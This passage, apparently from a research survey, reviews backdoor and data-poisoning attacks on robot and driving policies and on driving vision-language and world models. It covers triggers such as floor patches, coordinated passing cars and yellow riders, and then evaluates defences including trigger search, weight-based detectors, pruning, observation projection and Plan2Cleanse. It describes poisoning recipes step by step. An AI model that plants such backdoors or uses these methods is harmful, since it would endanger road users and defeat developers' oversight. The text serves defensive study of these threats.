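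These are the most informative figures from a physical robot, though the paper does not report the number of runs. DGBA also requires more access than its stated threat model allows. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only insert triggers into a small share of the training data and cannot change the rewards, but their training procedure also adds an objective that pushes the policy directly towards the target action at the poisoned steps. An attacker who only supplied images could not add this objective. The other attacks had to teach the action through rewards, so DGBA's lead may be partly due to this direct training as well as to its patches.

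The safety controller did not make the robot safe, either. One demonstration shows it driving forward into an obstacle with collision avoidance switched on.

### Which robot was first

The two teams released their papers a month apart, and neither cites the other:

| | DGBA | Daze |
|---|---|---|
| Released | January 2026 | February 2026 |
| What the attacker alters | Camera images and the training objective | Observations and the actions carried out |
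| Trigger on the real robot | Printed patch on the floor | Foam shape hanging in view |
| Sensors | Colour camera and lidar | Depth camera |
| Evidence from real robots | Success rates | Videos and recorded speeds |

Rathbun and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first reinforcement learning backdoor to cause harmful behaviour in real robots. Huang and colleagues say that earlier attacks had been developed and tested only in simulation. DGBA came out first, but *Beware Untrusted Simulators* appeared at ICLR 2026, which takes submissions months in advance, so the release dates don't show which team ran its experiment first.

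Later in 2026, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested backdoors on two commercial robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm, in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*. The arms' policies learned by copying human demonstrations, not from rewards. The researchers altered five demonstrations, or 10% of the total, so that the arm dropped an object when a common workshop item lay in a certain part of the scene. The attack worked in 8 to 10 of every 10 runs with this trigger, and the arms completed their task in 8 to 10 of every 10 runs without it.

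Zhang and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because it stays within the arm's limits on speed and force, so a controller that enforces those limits would not intervene. Similarly, a car that runs a stop sign at a steady speed makes no sudden movement, so a controller that only smooths commands and limits speed would not prevent it. Emergency braking might still prevent a crash if it detected cross traffic in time.

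### From an indoor robot to a road car

None of these robots had to read a road sign, and the Turtlebot2 could not have read one. Its depth camera measures the distance to each point in view, so it could not detect the flat lettering on a sign. The robot might recognise a stop sign by its eight-sided outline, but it would not detect a yellow note lying flat on the sign.

The TurtleBot3 has a colour camera, but its policy receives images of only 84 by 84 pixels. If the camera's view were 60 degrees wide, a stop sign 75 cm across would be about two pixels wide at 30 metres, and the yellow note would be much smaller than one pixel. During training, the DGBA patch was 16 pixels wide, nearly a fifth of the image's width. A yellow note would have to be about 35 cm from the camera to look that large. A road car's much sharper cameras let it recognise signs from a distance, but they still have to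 resolve a small trigger early enough for it to affect the decision.

The robot is also much slower than a car. A TurtleBot3 Burger moves at no more than 0.22 metres per second, so its camera takes about 100 pictures per metre. The same camera on a car at 50 km/h would take fewer than two. The robot therefore has many more chances to observe the trigger before it reaches the obstacle.

The surroundings were simpler too. Rathbun and colleagues built their real junction to match the simulated one, with nearly the same dimensions and flat walls to hide the background. Huang and colleagues used an indoor course with a fixed start and stationary obstacles. Neither policy had a map or a separate sign reader that could contradict what it had learned, and neither received further training after the poisoning. The robot experiments therefore did not test whether a carmaker would weaken the backdoor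 if it took a policy from a tampered simulator and trained it on its own recorded drives.

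## Poisoned driving data and backdoors in driving agents

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a driving agent by editing the carmaker's own recorded drives, if the agent is trained on them with offline reinforcement learning. The attacker does not need access to the simulator, the training code or the car.

Each entry in such a recording holds an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. Suppose careful drivers passed 1,000 stop signs and 1,000 speed limit signs. They braked at every stop sign, for a reward of −1, and continued at every speed limit sign, for a reward of 0. The recording has no examples of a driver continuing at a stop sign. A neural network may estimate the value of doing so as about 0, because continuing earned 0 at the speed limit signs. An agent training in a simulator would correct this estimate after a few crashes, but an offline agent cannot.

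Developers therefore use conservative algorithms, which discourage actions that the recording does not support. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the policy to actions similar to the recorded ones, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating values for unrecorded actions. All three would favour braking in this example. They protect the agent from gaps in the recording but rely on the recorded entries being accurate.

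An attacker could add a yellow note to some of the recorded stop signs and change those entries from "brake, −1" to "continue, 0". In the altered recording, drivers always continued at signs with a note and never crashed. Continuing at such a sign is then worth 0 and braking about −1, so the agent continues. Raising the crash penalty from 100 to 1,000 would make no difference, because the recording contains no crashes.

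### Who can edit the recording

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) assume that the attacker publishes or maintains a public dataset that other developers download. The attacker needs no access to the environment and does not know which algorithm the developers will use.

Attackers could also poison driving data through the companies that label it, according to Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. They point out that two well-known driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, credit the company Scale AI for labelling, and that a third, BDD100K, used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

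An annotator usually labels objects in images or the paths of other vehicles. Poisoning an offline agent also requires changes to the recorded steering, braking and rewards. A company that kept its original logs could compare them with the files the annotator returned, and it could calculate the rewards itself. Someone who downloads a public dataset has no original to compare it with, so a poisoned public dataset is the more plausible threat.

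### BAFFLE: learning the worst action from the data

The attacker first has to find a harmful action for each recorded situation. Entries with low rewards are a poor guide, because a reasonable policy usually made the recording and few of its actions are truly bad. Lowering the reward whenever the trigger is present would not work well either, since it discourages the recorded action without encouraging any particular bad one. Gong and colleagues instead train a second agent on the same recording to earn as little as possible. They then alter 10% of the entries:

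1. Add the trigger to the observation.
2. Replace the recorded action with the one the bad agent would take.
3. Replace the reward with a value higher than 75% of the rewards in the recording.

The attacker could use a larger reward, but several rewards higher than any others in the data would look suspicious. In the stop-sign recording, half the rewards are −1 and half are 0, so this rule would give the altered entries a reward of 0, the same reward the drivers earned at speed limit signs.

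Gong and colleagues tested nine training algorithms on three simulated robots and on a lane-keeping task in the CARLA driving simulator. The driving agent in CARLA receives 48-by-48-pixel images, and the trigger is a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the top left corner. Without the trigger, poisoning reduced the driving agents' performance by an average of 0.7%. When the square appeared for 20 steps in a row, about a tenth of a typical drive, performance fell by an average of 47.4%. The square had little effect on agents trained on unpoisoned data.

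That average is a poor measure of the danger to a competent driving agent. The best unpoisoned agent had a return of 440 on this task, but five of the nine poisoned agents had returns below 50 even without the trigger. The largest fall, 94%, was for an agent whose return was already below zero without the trigger. Three poisoned agents, one of them trained by behaviour cloning, had returns of 400 or more without the trigger, and the trigger reduced their returns by 9%, 36% and 36%.

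The timing of the trigger also mattered. When the square appeared at every tenth step, performance fell by only 20.1%, although the trigger was present for about the same total number of steps. The car has time to recover from an isolated wrong action, as it does from an isolated misread frame.

### Choosing which entries to poison

BAFFLE alters entries at random. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, alter half as many and choose them by how much each one would change the agent's Q-values:

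error = |r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|

The temporal-difference error is the gap between the target Y and the current estimate in Q-learning. The attacker trains a Q-network on the clean recording, calculates this error for every entry and poisons the 5% of entries with the largest errors.

Conservative algorithms create a further difficulty. If the attacker's action is too extreme, such as full steering lock at high speed, CQL will hold its value down because nothing like it occurs in the recording. Zhao and colleagues therefore begin with the recorded action and move it a few small steps in the direction that lowers its value:

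new action = a − η∇Q(s, a)

The step size η is small, so the result stays close to something the original policy did. The trigger is also mild. The attacker picks a sensor reading that normally rises and falls with others and sets it to its 95th percentile without changing the rest. A comparable trigger in a car might be a high speed reading while the wheels turn slowly, since each reading is ordinary alone but the combination is unusual.

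On a simulated two-legged robot trained with CQL, showing the trigger at every tenth step cut the return from 3,430 to 452. BAFFLE, with 10% of entries altered, cut it only to 1,336. With 5% of entries chosen at random, the return under attack was 2,972, so the selection of entries accounts for most of the effect in that test. The result depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. When it appeared at every twentieth step, the return was 3,166, and BAFFLE did about equally badly. Altering more entries can also reduce performance without the trigger, which a developer would notice. On a one-legged robot, raising the share from 5% to 10% cut the return without the trigger from 1,941 to 937.

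Zhao and colleagues did not test a driving task. Their method for finding bad actions also needs an action that can change by small amounts, such as a steering angle, so it does not apply to an agent that can only brake or continue.

### Triggers made of traffic

An attacker needs access to the car's software to add a white square to the corner of an image, but anyone with a car can change how the traffic around a victim looks.

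The first experiment of this kind, *Stop-and-Go* by Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), studied traffic jams on a simulated 230-metre ring road with 21 vehicles. When simulated human drivers control every vehicle, small differences in speed grow into waves of braking and accelerating. A single self-driving car can smooth out these waves if it is trained with rewards for steady traffic near a desired speed.

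The trigger is a combination of the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle in front and the gap between them. In what the researchers call an insurance attack, the driver in front wants the self-driving car to hit them from behind, since the rear car is usually at fault. In one run, the front driver slowed to about 2.2 metres per second while the self-driving car was 2.2 metres behind, travelling at 4.0 metres per second. A controller without the backdoor braked hard, while the backdoored one accelerated and closed the gap in about a second. The impact speed was only about 9 km/h, but the cars collided in all 20 runs with different starting conditions. A second trigger made the car brake and then speed up again, which brought the traffic jam back.

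Wang, Sarkar and colleagues trained the controller with rewards, then planted the backdoor through supervised learning. They retrained the controller on pairs of observations and actions, adding roughly 800 trigger samples to 80,000 ordinary ones, so that it copied actions the attacker had chosen. Without a trigger, the poisoned controller's average total reward was 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the unpoisoned one.

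A trigger made of three numbers at one moment can occur by chance in ordinary traffic. In *Don't Watch Me*, Yu and Liu (2022) instead used a series of manoeuvres by a nearby car. Their driving agent's network has a memory, which helps it interpret traffic over time and also lets it recognise the series. The agent observes the position, speed and heading of surrounding vehicles and chooses between turning left, turning right, cruising, speeding up and slowing down. The attacker plants the backdoor by altering rewards during training, keeping them close in size to the genuine ones. Yu and Liu report an attack success rate above 98.5% and a change of at most 3.1% in performance when the trigger is absent.

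### Two cars passing together

Chen and colleagues combined a traffic trigger with a poisoned dataset. In their main example, two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side, and the victim suddenly turns left. The attackers drive both cars and don't have to do anything that looks aggressive.

Writing out a realistic path for two coordinated cars by hand would be slow. Chen and colleagues give each attacking car a simple set of driving rules, a starting position and a speed, and let the simulator produce the path. They then score the result against a condition written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when:

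car 1 enters region R₁ between times t₁ and t₂, and car 2 enters region R₂ between times t₁ and t₂

If the score is positive, the cars met the condition and the run becomes a trigger example. Otherwise the program changes the starting positions and speeds and tries again. In the trigger examples, the attacker replaces the victim's recorded action with the sudden left turn and sets its reward to half the largest reward for completing a trip.

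An agent trained on these examples alone turned left far too readily, because one car passing by itself looks much like two cars passing together and also set off the backdoor. Chen and colleagues therefore kept runs that scored below −15 as near-miss examples and left the victim's correct action unchanged in them. Near misses caused every trip to fail without these examples. Adding them cut the failure rate to zero on the easiest of three driving tasks and to about 10% on the other two. The same method works for backdoors in sign classifiers.

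The experiments ran in MetaDrive, a simulator that builds roads from pieces such as junctions and roundabouts. The driver earns rewards for progress and loses 5 for a collision and 10 for leaving the road. Its input is a list of 259 numbers from the simulator, covering its own motion, its route and the distances to nearby vehicles. It receives no camera images, although the paper calls it an end-to-end system.

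Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data and added an equal number of near misses, so the attacker supplied about twice as many drives as the poisoning rate suggests. An annotator who handed back that many extra drives would be easy to catch. The researchers trained the agents with COptiDICE, an offline algorithm that did well on MetaDrive in earlier tests, and ran 100 trips for each condition. These are the results for the easiest task, where an honest agent earned 388.1:

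| Trigger | Reward, no trigger | Reward, with trigger | Failed trips, no trigger | Failed trips, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass together | 368.3 | 8.2 | 0% | 100% |
| One car passes, another overtakes and pulls in ahead | 359.7 | 15.4 | 0% | 100% |
| One car brakes ahead, another overtakes | 385.3 | 131.0 | 0% | 90% |

A failed trip is one that does not reach its destination. With the two-car trigger, the victim lost about 98% of its reward, meaning it left the road or crashed soon after the other cars passed.

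The paper's tables are inconsistent about which results belong to the medium task and which to the hard one. One table lists the honest agent's reward as 319 on the medium task and 267 on the hard one, and another reverses these figures. Together, the results for the two tasks still support the main finding. Every trip failed on both tasks when two cars passed together, compared with 15% and 33% when they did not. The trigger with a braking car was weaker, with 73% and 56% of trips failing.

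The attack also worked in simulated fog, which removed 5% of the distance readings, and in simulated rain, which made the road slippery. It was somewhat less effective against CDT, an offline algorithm designed to stay within a safety limit. With the trigger, 65% to 73% of CDT's trips failed, compared with 15% to 34% without it.

### How long such a trigger could stay hidden

A common trigger would expose the backdoor, so Chen and colleagues looked for a rare one in NGSIM, a set of vehicle paths recorded on American motorways and city streets in 2005 and 2006. Two cars passing together made up 0.130% of all passing events in their sample.

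They take this as evidence that the trigger is uncommon, which is true for a single car. A car that other drivers pass 20 times a day would meet the trigger by accident about once every 38 days. But a fleet of 1,000 such cars would meet it about 26 times a day. A short road test could miss the backdoor, but in a large deployment the repeated unexplained left turns would probably reveal it.

The attackers also had trouble making the trigger more specific. They tried to restrict it to cars passing at 60 mph by adding near-miss examples at other speeds, but the backdoor still activated at speeds from 25 to 80 mph. Triggers with only one car also worked, causing every trip to fail, but any driver who overtook the victim would set them off, so Chen and colleagues concentrated on triggers with two cars.

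### Smoothing and noisy training

Chen and colleagues tried two defences that a developer could apply without knowing the trigger. The first smooths the recorded actions by averaging each one with its neighbours, which softens sudden commands. For this test they also planted a backdoor that made the car brake suddenly. Smoothing reduced the failure rate with that backdoor from 100% to 21% on the easiest task, and to 24% and 31% on the others. It didn't help against the left-turn backdoor, which still caused every trip to fail.

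The researchers suggest that smoothing works poorly on turns because they involve both steering and speed. A simpler reason may be that a car that brakes too gently can still finish its trip, while one that turns half as sharply still leaves the road.

The second defence, DP-SGD, limits how far unusual examples can move the network's parameters during training and adds random noise to each update. Every triggered trip still failed, for both target actions and on all three tasks. Chen and colleagues say this is because the poisoned examples do not produce unusually large updates. With a tenth of the data poisoned, these examples are too common for DP-SGD to restrain as outliers.

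### Driving models that answer questions

Two attacks from 2026 target newer kinds of driving software, and neither victim learned from rewards.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, poisoned DriveVLM, a vision-language model for street scenes. The model is trained by supervised learning on examples that each pair six camera images and a question with a correct answer. To poison an example, the researchers used an image generator to add graffiti to walls in the images, translated the question from English into another language, such as Chinese, and replaced the answer with their own text.

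At a poisoning rate of 10%, the combined trigger produced the attacker's answer every time on both sizes of the model. Averaged over three poisoning rates, it succeeded in 86.7% of cases on the smaller model and 90.0% on the larger. Graffiti does little of this work. These are the averages for each half of the trigger by itself:

| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 30.0% | 11.7% |
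| Translated question only | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Both | 86.7% | 90.0% |

On the larger model, the translated question was a more effective trigger without the graffiti. An attacker who can add graffiti therefore has little power over this system unless they also control the language of the car software's questions. The success rates for single poisoning rates are all multiples of 5%, which would fit a test with only 20 triggered cases, so small differences between them mean little. The model answered questions about recorded images, and no vehicle acted on its answers.

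### A world model that forgets a cyclist

A video world model predicts the next few frames of a drive from the last few, and a separate action module uses the prediction to plan a path. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) planted a backdoor in the world model without changing the action module.

One attack altered eight-frame clips from nuScenes by pasting an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames and leaving the last four unchanged. A model trained on enough of these clips learns that yellow riders disappear. The poisoned clips are hard to spot from their last four frames, because those are genuine recordings of an empty road.

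The world model learns by predicting the next piece of recorded video, and the action module learns by imitating recorded human driving. Shuai and colleagues poisoned 5% of the clips and did not change any of the recorded paths:

| World model | Rider vanishes from prediction | Car keeps going | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean clips | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% of clips poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
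| 5% of clips poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The trigger is less precise than an attacker would want. A rider in blue caused both failures in 24.6% of cases, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4%. These rates are about two to two and a half times the clean model's failure rate with the yellow rider. A tester who tried ordinary cyclists might notice that something was wrong.

Shuai and colleagues compared planned paths with recorded drives and did not measure collisions. They also did not use reinforcement learning, but a world model can serve as a simulator for it, as in Wayve's early work. An agent trained inside the poisoned model would receive no penalty for driving at the rider, because the rider would disappear before the impact.

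### Simulators, recordings and road signs

None of these attacks involved a car on a road. Chen and colleagues left physical tests to future work and argue that their triggers are realistic because the simulated cars obey the limits of real ones. Physical tests of backdoors in reinforcement learning have so far used indoor robots, such as the TurtleBot3 that Huang, Ye and colleagues tricked with a printed patch. The driving attacks differ in how closely they approach a real drive:

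| Attack | How the victim learned | Trigger | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Sarkar and colleagues | Rewards, then copied actions | Speeds and gap | Traffic simulator |
| Yu and Liu | Rewards | Manoeuvres of a nearby car | Three driving scenarios |
| Gong and colleagues | Recorded actions and rewards | White square in the image | Driving simulator |
| Chen and colleagues | Recorded actions and rewards | Two cars' movements | Driving simulator |
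| Wang, Liang and colleagues | Prepared answers | Graffiti and a translated question | Recorded images |
| Shuai and colleagues | Recorded video and human driving | Rider in yellow | Recorded video |

In the simulators, a wrong action changed what the car encountered next, so the attack could cause a failed trip or a crash. The tests on recordings could only show what answers or plans the model would have produced.

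No published experiment appears to have used a mark on a road sign to trigger a backdoor in a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning. Gong and colleagues come closest when they suggest that an attacker could put a small sign on the road, but the trigger they tested was the white square. Yu and Liu discuss traffic-sign backdoors as attacks on the recognition system, which then passes a wrong label to the controls. The survey *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists several more backdoors, including one that makes a model read a red light as green in rainy weather, and these too appear to target recognition. Demontis and colleagues describe backdoors in reinforcement learning whose triggers include an opponent's series of actions and the state of neighbouring cars.

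The inputs of these driving agents help explain the gap. The agents in the studies by Chen and colleagues, by Yu and Liu, and by Wang, Sarkar and colleagues receive numbers about their own motion and the vehicles around them, but no information about signs. The CARLA driver in *BAFFLE* receives an image, but it is only 48 pixels wide. If the camera's view were 60 degrees across, a stop sign 30 metres away would fill about one pixel.

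## Detecting and removing poisoned behaviour

A developer who downloads a driving policy usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, what the trigger would look like or which action it would cause. Ordinary test drives reveal little if the trigger never appears. Defenders can search for the trigger, look for traces of it in the training data or the network's weights, retrain the network, or filter its observations. Each approach depends on something the developer may not have, such as the training data, access to the weights, observations known to be free of triggers, or a trustworthy simulator. Many of these defences began as methods for image classifiers, and some work poorly on policies.

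### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a well-known defence for classifiers, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible output a, it looks for the smallest patch that produces that output on many clean images:

s̃ = (1 − λ)·s + λ·Δ

minimise over λ and Δ: Σ L(π(s̃), a) + c·|λ|

The mask λ is 1 where the patch covers the image s and 0 elsewhere, Δ is the pattern on the patch, and c sets the penalty for a large mask. It should take a fairly large patch to make a network without a backdoor classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If a patch the size of a Post-it note works on almost every image, the network probably has a backdoor. The defender needs access to the network and some clean images, but not the training data.

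Kiourti and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on Breakout agents they had poisoned with TrojDRL. It found a patch close to the real trigger when the trigger led to a single target action. When the trigger led to random actions, Neural Cleanse produced a different false patch for each of the game's four actions. The method relies on a trigger pushing the network towards one output, but the random-action trigger spread the agent's choices over all four.

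Driving agents are also harder to defend because steering and braking commands can take any value within a range, so the defender cannot try every output one by one. In 2019, Kiourti and colleagues knew of no defence that covered agents with such outputs. They also pointed out that a trigger may affect only some inputs. For example, a note might work on stop signs but not on warning signs. A search that averages over pictures of every sign could miss such a trigger.

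### Looking for traces in the training data

Activation clustering runs the training examples through the trained network and groups them by the activity in its last layer. In a poisoned sign classifier, the images labelled "speed limit" should fall into two groups, one of real speed limit signs and one of stop signs with notes on them. The defender needs the training data, which rarely comes with a downloaded policy.

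This method failed on the poisoned Breakout agent because too few of its training states contained the trigger to form a separate group. Kiourti and colleagues then raised the poisoned share of the sample to 10%, but the method still grouped the poisoned states with clean ones. The clean states had formed two groups, apparently because the agent chose the target action for two different reasons in normal play, and the poisoned states fell into one of them. Asking for three groups did separate the poisoned states, but the researchers could tell only because they knew which states they had poisoned. The method would be even harder to use on a driving agent, which brakes for stop signs, red lights, pedestrians and slow traffic.

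Another classifier defence, spectral signatures, removes training examples that produce statistically unusual activity in the network, then retrains it on the remaining labelled images. A developer can't retrain an agent in the same way because its recorded states, unlike the images, have no correct actions attached. Sending the agent back into the environment for new experience may bring back poisoned states.

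### Inspecting the weights

Some detectors need no inputs. They calculate statistics from a network's weights and compare them with those of networks known to be clean or poisoned. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, tested such detectors, along with others that search for triggers, in a programme called TrojAI. Competing teams submitted software, and the standards agency NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), gives the results.

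The poisoned agents were trained in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent crossed a grid with randomly placed squares of deadly lava and could see only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. The trigger was a cross of five lava squares. Once the agent had seen it, the altered reward was given for stepping into that lava instead of for reaching the goal. In another, the agent had to remember an object from the start of a corridor, and the trigger was a pattern of colours on the walls. In a third, a wheeled agent drove to a target and avoided an obstacle. When other moving objects flanked or tailed it, it drove at the obstacle instead. This backdoor resembles the one that two passing cars activate.

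TrojAI usually scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5.

| Models tested | Date | Detectors counted | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents crossing lava | August 2023 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Agents with a memory task | September 2024 | 17 | 0.947 |
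| Wheeled agents | October 2024 | 8 | 0.950 |
| Street-sign classifiers | September 2022 | 96 | 0.924 |
| Botnet traffic classifiers | March 2024 | 3 | 0.814 |
| Windows malware classifiers | August 2024 | 5 | 0.721 |
| Instruction-following language models | October 2024 | – | Below 0.6 |

These averages overstate how well detectors typically perform. The first four rows leave out every detector with a ROC-AUC below 0.85, and the two malware-related rows use lower cut-offs because almost no detectors would otherwise have qualified. Even so, good detectors clearly exist for poisoned agents this small. Their size probably helps, since Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small networks and when the defender has similar models for comparison. TrojAI supplied such models, although some later rounds provided only one clean and one poisoned example. A carmaker with a single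 large policy may have no similar models to compare it with.

A detector with a high score can also raise many false alarms. One with a ROC-AUC of about 0.95 might catch 85% of poisoned agents and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones. If one downloaded agent in 100 were poisoned, only about 8% of the flagged agents would have a backdoor. Some clean networks add to the false alarms because they learn accidental shortcuts that look like planted triggers.

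Detectors were less accurate on better agents. In the memory task, they classified 94.9% of agents correctly when average clean reward was below 0.915, and 85.4% when it was higher. Among the wheeled agents, accuracy was 94.7% for shallow networks and 84.4% for deeper ones. Twelve of the 17 detectors misclassified one memory-task agent that had been poisoned with a particular colour pattern. Detectors for image classifiers also often did worse on models from rounds they weren't built for, so a carmaker could not assume that a detector tuned on grid worlds would work on a driving policy.

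### Pruning and retraining

Fine-pruning relies on the fact that a backdoor tends to use separate neurons in a network, as the yellow-square backdoor did in BadNets. The defender runs clean images through the network, removes neurons that stay mostly inactive, and trains what remains on clean images to recover lost accuracy. The defender needs the weights and clean labelled data, but does not need to know the trigger.

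TrojAI measured such repairs with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate / original attack success rate) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A repair that removes nine-tenths of the attack and keeps nine-tenths of the accuracy scores 0.81. On image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. The attack still worked 24% of the time, and the repaired networks' clean accuracy was only 71%. A system that recognised suspicious activity and corrected it scored 0.97, with the attack working 7% of the time and clean accuracy at 96%. However, its developers had trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned, with examples of the triggers, and few defenders could assemble such a collection for driving policies.

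Retraining a policy also requires a trustworthy environment, because a tampered simulator or experience buffer would plant the backdoor again. Even an untampered simulator might not remove the backdoor, because a policy that never encounters a yellow note during retraining is not penalised for driving past one. The developer could add random stickers and notes to the simulated signs, but this would help only if some resembled the trigger. Training for robustness to slightly altered observations does not cover such notes either.

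*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes two defences designed for reinforcement learning that try to be more selective. BIRD, from 2023, finds neurons that respond to the backdoor and suppresses them during retraining, which requires the weights and clean data. SHINE, from 2024, reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy to ignore it. It requires the weights but no clean data, and its designers intended it for poisoned environments. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its published results on Atari games, even with the official code and advice from SHINE's first author.

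Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet worked out how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance. A repaired model may still contain part of the attack, and a defender who never knew the trigger has no direct way to check.

### Cleaning what the policy observes

Instead of repairing the policy, a defender can remove the trigger from its observations. Bharti and colleagues introduced a method in 2022 that does this with a mathematical guarantee. The defender collects clean observations and finds the directions in which they vary most, using the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. The main directions form a "safe subspace" E. At each step the defender projects the observation onto E before the policy receives it:

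s_safe = UUᵀs

The columns of U are the chosen eigenvectors. Suppose an observation has only two numbers, one for how eight-sided the sign is and one for how much yellow is on it. If no clean sign has any yellow, the clean observations vary only in shape, and the projection sets the second number to zero:

| Observation | Shape, yellow | After projection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Brake |
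| Stop sign with note | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | Brake |
| Speed limit sign | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Continue |

The backdoor is still in the policy, but the policy never observes the note. The defender needs only clean observations from an environment the attacker has not tampered with, and doesn't have to know the weights or the trigger.

The guarantee depends on the trigger lying entirely outside E, in directions that clean observations hardly use. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) states this as a formal limit on the attacker, and *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) adds a bound on the average size of triggered observations. Under these conditions, a defender with enough clean observations can be confident that the cleaned policy performs close to an honest one. *ORAN-DEFEND*, which applies the idea to mobile phone network controllers, used 2,048 clean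 states but still recovered fully with only eight. A road camera's view varies in far more ways, so eight clean frames would be too few.

The assumption fails if the trigger resembles something normal. If the clean signs include yellow warning signs, the amount of yellow becomes one of the main directions of variation, so the projection keeps it and the note reaches the policy unchanged. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* confirmed this weakness. With 32,768 clean samples and a safe subspace of 20,000 dimensions, the method preserved the agent's performance and neutralised a simple trigger, but a trigger made from normal elements of the environment lay inside the subspace and still worked. The paper proposes looking for unusual activity inside the network instead, which requires access to the weights as well as clean data.

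### Searching for a series of events

A filter that examines one observation at a time is also poorly suited to detecting a trigger made of another driver's movements. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) looks for such triggers by training an opponent that is rewarded when the suspect agent does badly. If the opponent finds a series of moves that makes the agent fail, the defender retrains the agent to withstand it. The paper acknowledges that an attacker can weaken this defence by adapting to it, but argues that doing so would also make the backdoor less effective and less stealthy.

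Plan2Cleanse replaces the trained opponent with a search. The defender can query the agent and run a simulator, but needs neither the weights nor clean data. The search tries to find the series of opponent's actions that costs the agent most:

maximise over the opponent's actions: E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · (−rₜ)]

The defender uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for a series of moves that causes a failure. The search builds a tree of possible moves and runs more simulations on branches that have already done damage. Because a move can take any value within a range, at each point the search sometimes picks a new move at random and otherwise picks one close to the most damaging move so far. The defender then replays the best series to check that it reliably causes a failure.

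Chen and colleagues tested this on two games in which simulated robots race past each other, and on a controller for a mobile phone network. The table gives the share of 500 random starts from which each method found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes:

| Task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Humanoid robot | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
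| Network, backdoor activates easily | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Network, backdoor activates sometimes | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Network, backdoor activates rarely | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The search found no triggers in agents without backdoors. On the humanoid, it needed an average of 46 simulated steps for each trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. It can still miss rare triggers, and it missed the best-hidden backdoor in about a quarter of attempts.

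The second half of Plan2Cleanse works while the agent is acting. If the opponent makes a move close to one in a known trigger, the program compares the agent's next action with several simulated alternatives and chooses whichever has the highest expected return. At all other times the agent acts normally, so its performance without a trigger does not change.

When the trigger was present, the humanoid won 34.7% of its races without a defence, 39.7% with PolicyCleanse and 53.3% with Plan2Cleanse. A humanoid without the backdoor won 47.0%, so some of Plan2Cleanse's improvement probably came from planning ahead rather than from stopping the backdoor. PolicyCleanse did better on the four-legged robot, which won 40.3% of its races with PolicyCleanse and 31.3% with Plan2Cleanse.

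The researchers also compared defences against visible patches in two Atari games:

| Defence | Pong, with trigger | Pong, no trigger | Breakout, with trigger | Breakout, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.00 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.04 | 0.87 | 6.45 | 8.22 |
| BIRD | 0.96 | 0.96 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| Safe subspace | 0.97 | 0.97 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.95 | 1.00 | 20.50 | 22.93 |

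Neural Cleanse harmed the Breakout agent more than the backdoor did. BIRD and the safe subspace each scored the same with and without the trigger, so either they removed the trigger's effect completely or both scores came from the same test runs. Plan2Cleanse scored slightly lower than the safe subspace with the trigger present, but it needed no clean data and did not reduce the agent's score when the trigger was absent.

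A car would need a fast simulator to use this defence. In the phone network, 50 simulated steps took 26 milliseconds. Correcting each of the humanoid's actions took 2,000 steps, which would take about a second at the same speed. In that time the car in the earlier braking example would travel 10 metres, its entire stopping distance.

The search also works only if the defender sees the harm. In the earlier example, an agent that runs a stop sign crashes only one time in ten, so the defender would need 22 trials for a 90% chance of seeing a crash. The defender could avoid this problem by counting every missed stop sign as a failure, a kind of rule that Chen and colleagues allow the defender to add.

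A malicious simulator would defeat the method more completely. Under the Daze attack from *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, obeying the trigger does no harm in the simulator, so a search there would find nothing wrong. A planner that used the same simulator on the road would even choose to continue past a note, because the simulator penalizes braking at the note.

### Guarantees for recorded drives

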